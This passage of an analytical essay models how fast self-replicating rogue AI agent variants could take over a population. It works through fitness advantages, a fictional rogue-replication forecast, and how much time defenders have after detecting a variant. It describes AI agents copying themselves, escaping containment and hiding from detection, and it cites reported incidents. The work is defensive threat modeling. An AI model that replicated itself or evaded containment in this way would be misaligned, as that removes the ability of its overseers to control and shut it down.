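Suppose that copying is much more uneven than the Poisson distribution allows. Most agents never find a free server, but about one in ten does and starts ten copies there. The average is still one copy per agent, but the variance is close to 10, which reduces the effective population size from 1,000 to about 100. The variant then takes over once in about 430 attempts. When it succeeds, it needs an average of 190 generations, only slightly fewer than the 200 that a variant with no advantage would need. The basic estimate of 1,388 generations is too long by a factor of seven because the variant spreads mostly by chance.

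### A hundred thousand agents with a 10 percent advantage

The basic estimate is

2 × 11.513 / 0.0953 ≈ 242 generations

The correction for chance is much smaller this time. With 2Ns at 20,000, the corrected mean is

(2/0.0953) × (ln 20,000 + 0.577) ≈ 220 generations

The variant becomes the majority after about 110 of these, instead of 121. About 18 percent of such variants survive, so an investigator who saw the same change in several unrelated agents could reasonably expect one of them to spread.

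A 10 percent advantage could come from a small difference in skill, as in the earlier example with success rates of 33 and 30 percent. With that example's 40-hour generations, 220 generations take about a year, and the variant is in the majority after six months.

The variant's 10 percent advantage is unlikely to last a year if anyone is fighting the agents. Suppose defenders start to recognize the variant when it reaches 10 percent of the population, which takes 98 generations by the basic calculation. If their countermeasures reduce its advantage to 2 percent, the variant needs another 692 generations to finish taking over, for a total of 790, or 3.6 years with 40-hour generations.

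If slightly better countermeasures turned the advantage into a 5 percent disadvantage, the variant would never reach a majority, but it would take about 180 generations, or ten months, to decline from 10,000 agents to one. That is nearly twice as long as it took to rise. In that time, the variant could gain a further change that restored its advantage, and it would then start again from thousands of agents.

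### A million agents with a 100 percent advantage

A variant that leaves twice as many copies as the residents needs

2 × 13.816 / 0.693 ≈ 40 generations

At one generation per day, the faster-copying variant is in the majority after 20 days and has replaced nearly all the other agents after 40. The correction for chance that assumes small s is unreliable here, but directly modeling the random growth of the first copies and the random loss of the last residents changes the average takeover time by about one generation at most.

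One of Anthropic's tests suggests how an advantage this large could arise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that small models left notes for later copies of themselves. They succeeded in setting up a model on a new device 45 percent of the time in the first generation and up to 84 percent of the time in later ones. If a variant kept such notes, the residents did not, and their copying were otherwise identical, s would be 84/45 − 1, or 0.87. Takeover among a million agents would then take 44 generations.

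That is a generous reading of the test. The test compared earlier copies with later ones instead of comparing two competing types, and 84 percent was its best result. A variant's first few copies would have little to read, so its advantage would also take time to build up.

The calculation assumes that every copy inherits the variant's difference, but a difference stored in notes is easily lost. Suppose the variant leaves twice as many copies as a resident, but one in ten of them starts without its parent's notes and behaves like a resident. Each variant agent then leaves 1.8 variant copies for every copy that a resident leaves. The variant reaches half the population after 24 generations instead of 20, but its share levels off at 80 percent, leaving residents as the other 20 percent.

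### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The calculation can also start from a takeover time and give the copying advantage it would require. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional forecast that branches off in mid-2026 from *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. In it, people release a capable model's weights, and some send out copies with money and orders to multiply. About 100,000 rogue agents are running by November 2026. In early 2027, the US government uses a stronger model, Agent-2, for cyberwarfare. Within a month, Agent-2 is available to anyone with enough computing power, and it "quickly" replaces most of the rogue population. By April 2027, there are about 1 million rogue agents.

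The month is how long Agent-2 takes to become widely available, and the forecast puts no figure on the replacement itself. If the replacement also took 30 days and started from one copy among 100,000, the log advantage would have to be

r = 2 × 11.513 / 30 ≈ 0.77 per day

Starting from one copy is probably too strict, since many people in the story get hold of Agent-2 at about the same time. A rise from 1 to 99 percent in 30 days needs only

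r = 9.19 / 30 ≈ 0.31 per day

and a rise from 1 percent to a bare majority needs about 0.15. The exact number of agents makes little difference. In a comment on the forecast, its author doubts that Agent-2 could support more than a few million rogue instances, because the model is so large. If the population grew from 100,000 to 3 million during the takeover, r for a single starting copy would rise only from 0.77 to 0.88.

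What these rates mean for each agent depends on the length of a generation.

| Length of a generation | Advantage s needed from one copy | Advantage s needed from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 day | 115% | 36% |
| 33 hours | 187% | 52% |

If agents replaced themselves every hour, a very slight advantage would be enough. At the pace of the worm experiment, an Agent-2 copy would have to leave nearly three times as many surviving copies as a resident. That might be possible for a much stronger model, but Agent-2 also needs far more computing power, so it would have fewer machines to copy itself to.

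In the forecast, the population grows from 100,000 agents in November to a million in April, doubling about every 45 days. With r at 0.77 per day, the ratio of Agent-2 to other agents would double every 22 hours, so nearly all of Agent-2's early gains would have to come from displacing other agents.

The takeover is easier to explain if existing agents switched to Agent-2. In the story, 70 percent of the rogue agents in November exist to earn money, most of them for the people or companies that deployed them. Those owners could replace the old model with Agent-2, and so could an agent that controlled its own server. If 7 to 8 percent of the agents still running the old model switched each day, about 90 percent would have switched after 30 days, even if Agent-2 copied itself no faster than the old model. The forecast's "quickly" is plausible if agents switched models, but a takeover by copying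 alone would have to be very fast to match it.

#### The forecast and December 2026

The forecast's figure of 100,000 rogue agents was far above anything reported by early December 2026. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) said that AI agents had broken into systems and broken out of containment, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents of agents evading containment by September. Even if the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had been reproducing, they would have been less than 1 percent of the forecast number.

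Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, goes further and argues that rogue AI doesn't exist, because today's systems depend on people for electricity, hardware and maintenance, and people can turn them off. Gyges counts one big incident, in July, and none since. A small population of agents on stolen machines could still go unreported. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. But 100,000 agents would be much harder to miss than a handful, and in the forecast governments are already hunting them by November. The forecast's starting population has not appeared, but for now its numbers are useful for calculations.

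### Time left after first detection

If an observer first notices a variant when it makes up 1 percent of the population, the time left until it makes up half is

ln(99)/r ≈ 4.6/r

This holds for a population of any size. The observer has about 48 generations at s = 0.10 and fewer than seven at s = 1.

The table gives the days left until the variant makes up half the population. The first rate comes from the example with success rates of 33 and 30 percent, and the other two come from the forecast.

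| Share when first noticed | r = 0.06 per day | r = 0.31 per day | r = 0.77 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 115 | 22 | 9 |
| 1% | 77 | 15 | 6 |
| 10% | 37 | 7 | 3 |

Noticing the variant at a tenth of the share at which it would otherwise be detected gains about 2.3/r days. That is more than a month for the slowest variant but only three days for the fastest, so better monitoring gains the least time against the variants that need the quickest response.

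Noticing a variant also takes less evidence than knowing that it is spreading. When a variant's share is 1 percent, a random sample of 299 agents has a 95 percent chance of including at least one variant agent, but a single unusual agent could easily belong to a variant that is about to die out. A sample of 1,000 would include ten variant agents on average, and the variant's share would have to slightly more than double before a second sample of 1,000 was likely to show growth at the 5 percent significance level. That wait takes about a sixth of the time left.

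A delay in detection matters more the faster the variant spreads. Suppose defenders take ten days, the median that Air and colleagues cite for ordinary intrusions, to learn that a variant has reached 1 percent of the population. At r = 0.06 per day, the variant has grown to 1.8 percent by then, and defenders have 67 days before it makes up half the population. At r = 0.31, it has reached 18 percent, and they have about five days. At r = 0.77, it already makes up 96 percent.

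Defenders would also count only the agents they catch, which are not a random sample. If they caught variant agents half as often as residents, a variant that made up 1 percent of the catch would make up about 2 percent of the population. At r = 0.31 per day, that mistake would make them expect the takeover a little over two days too late. Their estimate of r would still be correct, because a constant bias lowers every measurement of the log odds by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. But if the variant got better at hiding as it spread, they would underestimate r and overestimate how much time they had left.
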